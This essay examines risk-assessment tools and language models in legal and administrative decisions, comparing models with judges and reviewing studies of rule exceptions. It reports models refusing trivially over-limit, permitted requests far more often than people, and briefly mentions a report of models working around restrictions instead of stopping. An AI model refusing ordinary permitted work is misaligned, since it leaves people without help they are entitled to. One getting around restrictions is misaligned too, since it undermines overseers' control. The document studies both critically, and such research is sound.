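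Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". Chief Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, rejected the government's argument that this duty did not extend to the validity of test results. Even a correctly recorded score will mislead the people who rely on it if the tool doesn't work for that prisoner. He held that the service had broken the statute because it had known of concerns about cultural bias since 2000 and had continued to use the tools without research to settle the matter. Two of the nine judges dissented on this point because they read the provision as a duty to keep accurate records.

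The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court found it enough that the service had not checked the tools despite having good reason to, so Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong.

His constitutional claims failed because of the same lack of research that had put the prison service in breach of the statute. To show that the use of the tools was arbitrary, and so violated his right to liberty, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to the government's aims, such as public safety. The evidence didn't show this, since a tool can predict less well for one group and still have some predictive value. To show unequal treatment, he needed evidence that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher conditions for them, and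 there was none.

The court granted a modest remedy. It declared that the service had breached its duty, but it did not ban the tools or reopen past decisions. To keep using them, the service had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and depending on the answer it might have to change them or give them up. By that standard the Dutch service did better at first, because it commissioned a local test before it used OxRec, but it then did little about the results.

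Later research gives some support to those who wanted to keep the tools. A 2018 study by Mark Olver and colleagues covered about 1,000 men who had taken part in treatment for sexual offending in Canadian federal prisons, more than a third of whom were Indigenous. The Indigenous men scored higher on the VRS-SO and reoffended more often, and the scale predicted reoffending among both Indigenous and non-Indigenous men. In 2020, Seung Lee, Karl Hanson and Julie Blais reported that STATIC-99R also predicted sexual reoffending among Indigenous men in Canada. These results make it hard to argue that the scores are meaningless for Indigenous prisoners.

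Predicting better than chance is a weak standard, however. As with OxRec, it does not show whether a given score means the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Even a good calibration result would depend on how researchers count reoffending, usually by new charges or convictions. If 20% of the men in each of two groups commit another offence, and the police catch half of the offenders in one group and a quarter in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 10% and 5%. A tool that predicts exactly those rates will pass the calibration test, but it will rate the first group as twice as dangerous as the second even though both reoffend at the same rate.

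## Do language models follow the law more strictly than judges do?

Unlike a risk score, a language model can read the same briefs, statutes and precedents as a judge, so researchers can compare their decisions. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, did this with two cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges. In both, most of the models they tried followed the law more closely than the judges did. How much this favours the models depends on why the judges departed from the law.

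### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić. As chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav army, he had supported a Bosnian Serb force that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting the force's crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

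The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received an earlier decision holding that specific direction was not required, which supported upholding the conviction. The others received one holding that it was required, which supported reversal. Neither precedent was binding, so a judge could lawfully reject it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Their later conduct has no obvious bearing on whether the law requires specific direction.

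Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant, but the defendant mattered more to the judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) then gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and were not swayed by the defendant.

Posner and Saran ran the case 100 times on GPT-4o, 25 times for each combination. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so they gave it summaries of both. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates were calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

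| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld Vuković's conviction 93% of the time and Horvat's 56% of the time. Almost all of that gap comes from the first two rows. The 31 judges were split into four groups, so each of their figures is based on about eight people. The judges also upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured him as when it did not. Neither respect for precedent nor sympathy would produce that, so chance probably played a part.

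The weak influence of precedent is better established than the size of the sympathy effect. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar case to 299 judges in seven countries. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

GPT-4o did not always follow the precedent. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when the precedent supported reversal. That is a difference of 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for the students. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding decisions because appeal courts usually uphold them and the model learned from texts about those courts.

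A newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was much stricter. It differed from the judges in the table by 58 to 60 points and from the students by 33. A decision-maker who always followed the precedent would show nearly the same gaps, an average of 58 points from the judges and 35 from the students.

The judges never mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons. GPT-4o cited the precedent in 99% of runs, compared with 61% of judges and 63% of students. It never discussed how the ruling would affect future behaviour, which 63% of students did. Three judges voted to reverse although their reasons supported affirming, and the table uses data corrected for this. Posner and Saran found no such mistakes by GPT-4o, though the judges had been working under time pressure.

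### Prompting GPT-4o to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then changed GPT-4o's instructions to try to make it decide more like the professional judges. They first asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted that 18 would uphold the conviction in three of the four combinations and 17 in the other, so its predictions barely changed with the precedent or the defendant.

Next they told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account because real judges often do. In its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but wrote that it did not negate his guilt. The difference between the two defendants was still not significant, and the effect of the precedent disappeared. Rewording the instruction twice, once to ask about remorse, did not make the difference significant either.

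They also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which trapped cavers kill and eat one of their party and five fictional judges disagree about whether to convict the survivors. They asked it how those five judges would decide Horvat's appeal, and it predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. So it could describe a judge who departs from the law. But when they told it to decide the appeal as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time, using the policy arguments a realist might raise to explain why the precedent was right.

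Telling GPT-4o that it was a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing. The only prompt that produced a significant sympathy effect asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. GPT-4o then agreed with the conviction of the remorseful Horvat more often than with that of the unrepentant Vuković. The judges had been more lenient to Horvat, so the effect ran in the opposite direction. Posner and Saran say the prompt brought the model closer to the judges by making it sensitive to sympathy, but the result is better evidence that a change of wording can have unintended effects.

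One explanation they offer is that the model learned from textbooks and judicial opinions, which give the official account that judges apply the law and do not make it. Another is that its developers trained it to respect the rule of law. If judges leave their real motives out of their opinions, training a model on more opinions would not teach it those motives.

Posner and Saran's earlier conclusion that AI cannot replicate part of what judges do goes further than their experiment, which showed only that instructions alone did not make GPT-4o do it. They did not train a model for this task, so training might still work. Their tests of newer models mostly gave the same result. In 12 of 14 reruns, including two of GPT-4o with different settings, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exception was GPT-4.1, which in one of its two tests decided against the precedent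 more often than with it.

### A car accident

Critics of the first study pointed out that war crimes appeals are far from a judge's normal work, but the second case was routine. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. Beatrice Parker was severely injured while her friend was driving. A court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

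Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where a standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse, and which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This made eight versions of the case.

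Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran each version 25 times. The model chose the law the experimenters had designated as correct in all 200 runs, while 32 of the 61 judges (52%) did. Sympathy had no detectable effect on the model or the judges. The table combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions.

| Court | Accident | Designated law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
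|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

For the judges as a whole, the designated law made almost no difference. They applied the cap in 9 of the 28 cases where the law called for it (32%) and in 10 of the 33 where it did not (30%). Ten of 13 judges followed Wyoming's rule, while 22 of 48 followed South Dakota's standard. That fits the common view that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but 13 judges is a very small sample. In a working paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) described the evidence for this view as stronger than the evidence that the law mattered at all. In the published article, they call the evidence for both "at best weak".

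### Why so few judges applied the cap

If every judge had chosen the designated law, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought the cap unjust. The file described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. Whether Parker was likeable made no difference, perhaps because judges believed that even an unpleasant victim deserves full compensation.

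The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard. We would expect this if judges disliked the cap and the standard gave them more room to avoid it. Posner and Saran accept that the sample is too small to establish that judges dislike the cap.

The judges' written reasons give it limited support. In Wyoming, the two judges who avoided the cap, contrary to the rule, wrote that applying the cap would offend public policy, and relied on an exception for such cases. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose Nebraska law when the rule designated Kansas law, and none mentioned the cap. Nine of them mistakenly wrote that the two friends lived in different states. The driver had moved away only after the accident, and the test depends on where they lived when it happened.

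Nine other South Dakota judges departed in the opposite direction, applying the cap when they should not have, and five of them made the same mistake about where the friends lived. This suggests that the mistake was not just a pretext for helping Parker, though some judges may have had unstated motives, since the judges in the war crimes case did not write down what seems to have moved them. At least 14 of the 26 departures in South Dakota involved a plain error, and in five of those the error cost Parker $500,000.

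Some of the other departures may have been lawful. South Dakota takes its standard from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law. Under it, a judge considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. When the parties live in the same state, that state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, but the judge is not required to apply its law.

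South Dakota's supreme court had chosen the law of the parties' shared home state in two earlier cases, but a lawyer could argue that those cases were different. One, for instance, involved a defamatory letter sent from one state to another, while this accident and its injuries were concentrated in a single state. One of the judges in the experiment chose Kansas law because the car was rented in Kansas, the accident happened there and Parker was treated there. The judge thought the shared home in Nebraska was trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran are not sure that such a decision is wrong.

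If they are right to doubt it, the 52% figure makes the judges look less obedient to the law than they were, because 48 of the 61 were applying a standard that may have allowed either answer. Only the Wyoming cases clearly had one designated answer. In those cases, GPT-5 was right in all 100 runs, while three of the 13 judges departed from the rule, two of them on a stated legal ground. The model was still more reliable, but there is little evidence for the comparison.

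Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's score of 100%, but other models scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4o's 21 departures were all in South Dakota and all avoided the cap. Twelve of these answers repeated the judges' mistake about where the friends lived, and seven referred to Nebraska's lack of a cap, sometimes as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. GPT-5, the later model, showed no sign of either tendency.

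Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the friends' home state, whichever state's court it was deciding for, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Checking only whether its answers were consistent would not have revealed the problem.

### More reliable, or missing something?

A formalist can read these results as showing that the model did better than judges. GPT-5 processed a long file, handled the driver's move correctly, and treated the paramedic and the drug dealer alike. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, by Kleinberg and colleagues, that partly supports this reading. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A risk score predicted this better than the judges did and could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase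 in crime. This was partly because many judges also considered how serious the charge was, which the law had excluded.

Posner and Saran lean towards the opposite reading. They argue that judges help keep the law acceptable to the public when they bend a rule to avoid a bad outcome, and that a model that never does this lacks something judges have. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o decided like the students. They reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students make better judges than professionals.

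This argument is weaker than it looks, because students may follow a precedent more carefully than judges on one narrow question without being better at the rest of the job. It also assumes that the judges' departures came from experience, which a formalist would dispute. In the war crimes case, the judges seem to have responded to how the defendant behaved afterwards, which Spamann and Klöhn call bias. In the car accident case, more than half of the South Dakota departures included a plain mistake. The clearest examples of judges acting on a sense of justice are the two in Wyoming who wrote openly that the cap should not apply. No experiment of this kind can settle whether a machine judge ought to do the same.

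### Unstable answers

Other researchers have found language models much less dependable on legal questions. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 hard questions based on real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 with the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, set to zero. The models still sometimes named a different winner when given exactly the same question again. According to Posner and Saran, some models did this on up to half of the questions.

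GPT-4o was also inconsistent in the war crimes case. Posner and Saran repeated their 100 runs with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to make a run repeatable, and 24 of the decisions changed. The overall pattern stayed the same, so their conclusions about precedent and sympathy still hold. But a defendant gets only one decision, and it could change from one run to the next.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's answer. In an early test of how language models interpret contracts, Hoffman and Arbel reworded the prompt for each of five scenarios in 20 ways. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) recounts that Choi expanded the test to 2,000 rewordings per scenario and found the models unreliable, though how unreliable depended on the model and its training. Waldon and colleagues (2025) report that slight differences in wording often produced markedly different answers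 to legal questions. They also argue that the text these models learn from does not represent ordinary language, which matters when a court wants to know a word's ordinary meaning.

In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal texts in eight cases from a US federal appeals court were ambiguous. The model disagreed with the court half the time, no better than chance, though eight cases are too few to conclude much.

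GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all date from 2024 or earlier. On the car accident, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the designated answer in every run, and GPT-5 still did so when Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to say it was in an experiment. The later models are clearly more stable on that case. But one rewording is a far easier test than 2,000 rewordings, and a model that is stable on a routine question may still give inconsistent answers to one that divides lawyers.

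### What the two cases left out

In both experiments, the file contained settled facts, each side's best arguments, and the relevant law. The model only had to choose between two outcomes. In real cases, judges often have to work out which facts matter and look for law that neither side has mentioned.

Because the experiment supplied the law, it also doesn't show whether GPT-5 would notice that the law in a real file was out of date. The judges decided the accident case in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019. GPT-5 received the old materials and applied the cap where they called for it, which was correct for the experiment.

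Posner and Saran agree with critics that running a model many times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking many people. The 200 runs therefore show only that one model handled eight versions of one case perfectly. If GPT-5 got another area of law wrong, it might make the same mistake in every run, as GPT-4.1 did in Wyoming.

In both cases, the people who made the rules had foreseen the kind of situation that arose. Drivers often have accidents away from home, and courts developed these rules to deal with them. A legislature that caps damages at $250,000 knows that some badly injured people will receive less than they have lost. A judge who avoids the cap is disagreeing with the legislature, whereas Aristotle meant equity for cases the legislature had not foreseen.

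The heating grant was such a case, because nobody who wrote the income limit was thinking of insurance money for a burned house. We cannot tell from GPT-5's perfect score whether it would have paid that grant. The model may have followed the law in all 200 runs because nothing in the accident justified an exception, or because it never makes exceptions.

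## Can a machine be taught when to make an exception?

To test whether a model can make an exception, researchers need cases where a rule's wording covers the facts but most people would set the rule aside.

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents an early collection of such cases. Its 148 short stories concern three rules: no jumping the queue, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. For each story, the answer most American respondents gave counted as right. Of 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without queuing, but only 5% would let somebody skip the line because their flight leaves in three hours.

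The pool stories also varied the reason for the rule. When the camp banned cannonballs because the noise distracted children in the art tent, 70% of people would let a child jump in to escape a bee. When the ban was meant to protect artwork from splashes, only 32% would make an exception for a girl too small to make much noise but who still makes a big splash.

Jin and colleagues asked models to predict the majority's answer. They prompted a model to reason in steps taken from moral psychology, and it beat the best existing model by 6.2 points on F1, a score that rewards finding the permitted exceptions without inventing others. But a model that can predict an exception may still fail to make one. GPT-4o correctly described judges who depart from the law, but did not depart from it when Posner and Saran told it to.

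### A cent over the limit

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) asked 303 people in the United States and 13 language models to make decisions in ten scenarios. Each scenario had a simple policy and a request that breaks it, and each request had six levels. In one scenario, a friend who is baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour for no more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. Each person saw every scenario once, at a random level, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations of scenario and level.

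At $10.01, 92.3% of people bought the flour. In another scenario, a welfare counsellor can hand out food stamps the same day only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less. Other families may wait up to 45 days. When a family's income was $151, 79.1% of people handed out the stamps the same day. People were much stricter about large violations. Most (59.6%) would deliver a pizza to a customer 0.01 miles outside a ten-mile limit, but only 9.4% would deliver one 15 miles outside it.

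The models refused almost every request, often regardless of how small the violation was. For each developer, the table shows how many of the 60 combinations its models, taken together, refused significantly more often than people did.

| Developer | Models | Stricter than people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 60 of 60 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 | 58 of 60 |
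| Meta | Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout | 55 of 60 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash Lite | 48 of 60 |

OpenAI's models were therefore stricter than people even about the flour at $10.01 and the family with $151.

These counts make the evidence look more precise than it is. DiSorbo and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so a thousand requests to GPT-4o about one combination are closer to a single decision than to a thousand. Still, models from four developers were all too strict across ten quite different scenarios, which is hard to attribute to chance.

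The scenarios also mix two reasons for making an exception. The flour, the pizza and the food stamps are near misses, where the violation is too small to matter. An encoded rule can allow for near misses with a tolerance, as red-light cameras do. In other scenarios, there is a good reason to depart from the rule. A shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, but the customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived. In that case, 72.7% of people would accept the return. A driver at a red light sees that somebody has fainted on the pavement ahead, and 83.3% would drive through to help. The models were most flexible in these two scenarios, though they still refused most of the shirt returns.

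The woman whose house burned had a good reason for an exception, but her income on paper was almost double the limit. A model that had learned only to make exceptions for incomes slightly over the limit would still refuse her the heating grant.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways to make the models' decisions more like people's. The first was to tell the models to decide by an ethical theory, such as consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, or virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. This changed the models' reasons much more than their decisions. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour for $10.01 under both theories. Its consequentialist reason was that the friend might be upset about the overspending, and its reason under virtue ethics was that buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity.

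The second method was to have the model reason in steps before answering. GPT-4o-mini had differed significantly from people in all 60 combinations, and with step-by-step reasoning it still differed in 51. Models that reason in steps without being told to, such as o1, were also strict.

Fine-tuning worked much better. It continues a model's training on a small set of examples, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers resemble those in the examples. Some models were trained only on people's yes-or-no answers, and others also on the short explanations people had written.

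DiSorbo and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's. For the flour at $10.01, 7.7% of people refused, so a model that always refused would have a gap of 92.3 percentage points, and one that never refused would have a gap of 7.7. Having GPT-4o-mini reason in steps reduced its average gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The table gives the gaps for the two models they fine-tuned.

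| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on new scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn how people decide, not just what they decide. The results for GPT-4o support this, because training on 50 answers with explanations per scenario brought its decisions closer to people's than training on 303 without them. But Gemini's decisions came slightly closer to people's after training on answers without explanations, so explanations are not always necessary.

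The figures for GPT-4o also cover fewer scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejects training sets that appear to break its usage policies. It accepted the explained answers for only five scenarios and the bare answers for four. It rejected the answers about driving through the red light, possibly because they involved physical danger. Examples that teach a model to make good exceptions can evidently look a lot like examples that teach it to break rules.

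For the last row of the table, DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one scenario and tested it on the other nine. A model that had seen only people's answers about flour, for instance, had to decide about food stamps and pizza. Both models' answers were still much closer to people's than they had been without fine-tuning. Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. This may be partly because the results average over several fine-tuned versions, and a mixture of strict and lenient versions can resemble a divided public.

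A model could also have come closer to people simply by refusing less often. To check this, DiSorbo and colleagues compared the models' refusal rates with people's after rearranging the six levels in all 720 possible orders. The match was best with the levels in their true order, so the models had learned something about which requests deserve an exception.

However, the new scenarios were much like the earlier ones. Each stated a policy in a sentence or two, described a request that broke it, and asked for a yes or no. A benefits file is longer, and nobody has marked the fact that matters. The forced choice also ruled out some sensible responses, such as phoning the friend. When GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, it suggested telling the friend about the price.

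### Later models

The developers of all 13 models have since released newer ones. Two tests from 2026 used later models, but with written exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson and Kozak (2026) studied rules in which one exception cancels another. For example, a tenant must insure the flat unless the landlord has insured it, but the tenant's duty returns if the landlord's policy has lapsed. In 20 difficult scenarios about construction insurance, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got every answer right, while three other model configurations all failed on the same case.

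A conventional program that applied encoded rules also got all 20 right. It was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 further cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, although prompt format explained much of GPT-5.4's shortfall. So there is still a good case for encoding exceptions that are known in advance, as Sergot and colleagues did with the nationality act. Neither result shows whether a machine can handle exceptions that nobody has listed.

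Newer models can also grant exceptions too readily. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested whether models apply a written policy correctly to a conversation. A common failure was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed relevant, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply. For example, a model might waive a rule that has an exception for emergencies because a customer called a missing birthday cake an emergency. An agency that only made its model less strict could easily end up with this problem instead.

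### Separating a rule from its purpose

Fine-tuning requires examples and access to the model's training, so Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get similar results with a prompt. The prompt makes the model work through four steps:

1. State the person's goal and, separately, the rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, which must hold for reasons such as safety or law, or as a soft guideline, such as a budget.
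3. Compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it.
4. Decide, and give reasons based on the earlier steps.

Khan's example is a new employee's laptop that costs $1,501.50 when the budget is $1,500. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o refused to buy it. With the four steps, it classified the budget as a soft guideline, reasoned that the employee's delay would cost more than $1.50, and bought the laptop.

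Across 20 scenarios, GPT-4o gave the answer Khan considered right 19 times with this prompt, 16 times with an ordinary prompt and 15 times when told to think step by step. The improvement over the ordinary prompt comes from three scenarios, and Khan wrote the scenarios and decided the right answers in advance. DiSorbo and colleagues had found the same model far too strict, so its 16 correct answers with the ordinary prompt show how much these tests depend on the choice of questions.

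Khan's scoring counted only one answer as wrong. A user asked a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had decided beforehand that the assistant should agree, but the model refused because it classed the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint. Khan then praised the refusal as the safer choice. He may be right, but if he can change his mind about the correct answer, we can't conclude much from the 95% score.

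The second step is a particular problem for legal decisions. The prompt lists legal implications as a reason to call a rule a hard constraint, so a model that followed it would probably refuse the family with $151. Fuller and Judge Earl were arguing about legal rules, which the prompt puts in the stricter class before their argument can be considered.

### Labels that teach strictness

A model trained on labelled examples can be too strict because of the question the labellers were asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's pet policy and a forum's comment rules. Each code prohibited three features. For example, a dog broke the pet policy if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

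The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people online to label them. One group answered only three factual questions, such as whether the dog was large, and the researchers recorded a violation if a person answered yes to any of them. Another group read the policy, judged whether the dog broke it, and then marked the reasons. Twenty people from each group labelled every item.

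Logically, the two methods should give the same result, since a dog breaks the policy exactly when it has one of the three features. But the factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. For 37.8% of the meals, the two groups gave significantly different answers.

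This can change a decision. Suppose 12 of 20 people say that a spaniel is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking, but only 8 of another 20 say that it breaks the pet policy. If a majority decides, the dog has to leave under the first method but can stay under the second.

The researchers had not told the people who answered the factual questions what the answers were for, which might have explained the difference. They therefore told a third group about the setting, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody, whereas a mistaken description harms nobody.

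They then trained models on each type of label and tested how well the models predicted people's judgments about violations. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported more false violations under all four codes. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding between 50% and 95% of the training examples. The models were small image and text classifiers, but the labels would be just as misleading for a larger model.

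Few of these cases were exceptions in the strict sense. The labellers were mostly deciding whether a vague word such as "large" applied, a question Hart would have placed in the penumbra. But an agency could make the same mistake with exceptions. Suppose it trains a model to detect undeclared income and then stops paying everyone the model flags. The people who labelled the examples never had to decide whether anyone should lose a payment, so the model could not learn when an official would let a doubtful case go.

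### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An agency can have a model decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person, instead of teaching it to make exceptions. The usual method is a confidence threshold. The town with the fitted score, for instance, could pay applicants who score above 90%, refuse those below 10%, and send everyone in between to a clerk.

Suppose 1,000 people apply. The program decides 700 of the cases and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 21 mistakes. The clerk decides the other 300 and gets 10% wrong, or 30. The program would have got 30% of those 300 wrong, or 90. The threshold therefore reduces the total number of mistakes from 111 to 51, and the clerk reads 300 files instead of 1,000. The threshold works because the program makes most of its mistakes on cases where its score is near the middle.

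Suppose ten more people apply after their houses burn down, each with the same entries on the form as the woman in the earlier example. They all score 3%, so the program refuses them and no clerk sees their files. The 3% may be accurate for the old files, in which clerks approved about three in every hundred applicants with that income. But none of the applicants in those files had lost a house to fire, so the figure can't be used to predict whether a clerk would approve these ten.

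A wider range doesn't solve the problem, because no threshold can separate people who have the same score. If the town referred everyone who scored between 2% and 98%, the clerk would see these ten files, but also those of all the well-paid dentists who score 3%.

The town could get further by adding a space for unusual circumstances to the form, so that a language model could at least read about the fire and send the file to a clerk. The town would still need to test the model each time it changed, because, as Simpson and Kozak warn, the accuracy of leading models can shift without notice. The town could also have a clerk check one in 20 automatic refusals at random. Each of the ten applicants would have only a 5% chance of being picked, but the chance that the clerk saw at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. One such file might be enough for the clerk to notice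 the problem and look for the others.

### Judgment or obedience

Developers have to decide how much freedom to give a model when its instructions do not fit a case. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while remaining under human oversight.

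According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own.

Aristotle and Judge Earl would have recognised the first problem, but the Spec's solution is more cautious than theirs. Earl imagined what the legislators would have said about a murdering heir and decided accordingly. Under the Spec, a model may predict what a person would choose after more thought, but it may not treat the prediction as a decision the person has already made and should raise the matter with them instead. That works well in the flour example, because the model can reach the friend. A model applying a statute cannot ask the legislature, and the official in charge may also lack the authority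 to make an exception.

Written guidance for models has gaps, as statutes do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that in more than 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models gave significantly different responses, and links high disagreement to problems in an earlier version of OpenAI's Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new version have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

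There is also the opposite risk, that a model will make exceptions it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same month, describes cases in which the company's models worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A model pursuing a goal may treat a restriction much as it would a pointless rule about flour.

Fine-tuning a model to make exceptions in one scenario changed its decisions in nine others. We want this transfer if the model has learned to consider a rule's purpose, but not if it has learned that rules are negotiable. None of the ten scenarios involved a security restriction, so the experiment cannot show whether the fine-tuned models would have become more willing to get around one.

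### Is the majority right?

DiSorbo and colleagues treat a model as better when its refusal rate is closer to people's, but an agency should not always prefer the closer model. When the pizza order was 0.01 miles outside the limit, 40.4% of people refused to deliver. A model that always delivered would agree with the majority, yet its refusal rate would be 40.4 points from the human rate. A model that refused at random four times in ten would match the human rate almost perfectly. Most agencies would rightly prefer the model that always delivered, because the random one could give two neighbours different answers for no reason.

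Agreement with the majority is a more sensible target, but the majority's view depends on whom the researchers ask. The 303 participants made ten decisions in about 11 minutes and were not responsible for the consequences. A real welfare counsellor who ignores the income limit may be breaking the law, and must also consider the next family, which has $152. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals might follow the rules more closely, that people in other countries might decide differently, and that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

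Exceptions that people approve of can also favour people they like. In one scenario, an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to his father, who is leaving for a hospice in one version and a music festival in another. Here sympathy seems a good guide, because the reason for the journey matters. But a model trained on the judges' votes in the war crimes appeal would probably learn to favour remorseful defendants, even where remorse has no bearing on the legal question. Adding the judges' written reasons to the training data would not help, because they left out the influence of remorse.

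Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting new judgments under conditions designed to reduce bias, instead of copying past decisions. An agency might hide names and photographs, give participants time to hear both sides, and include people from affected communities. This would cost much more than an online survey, but it would give the model better examples to learn from.

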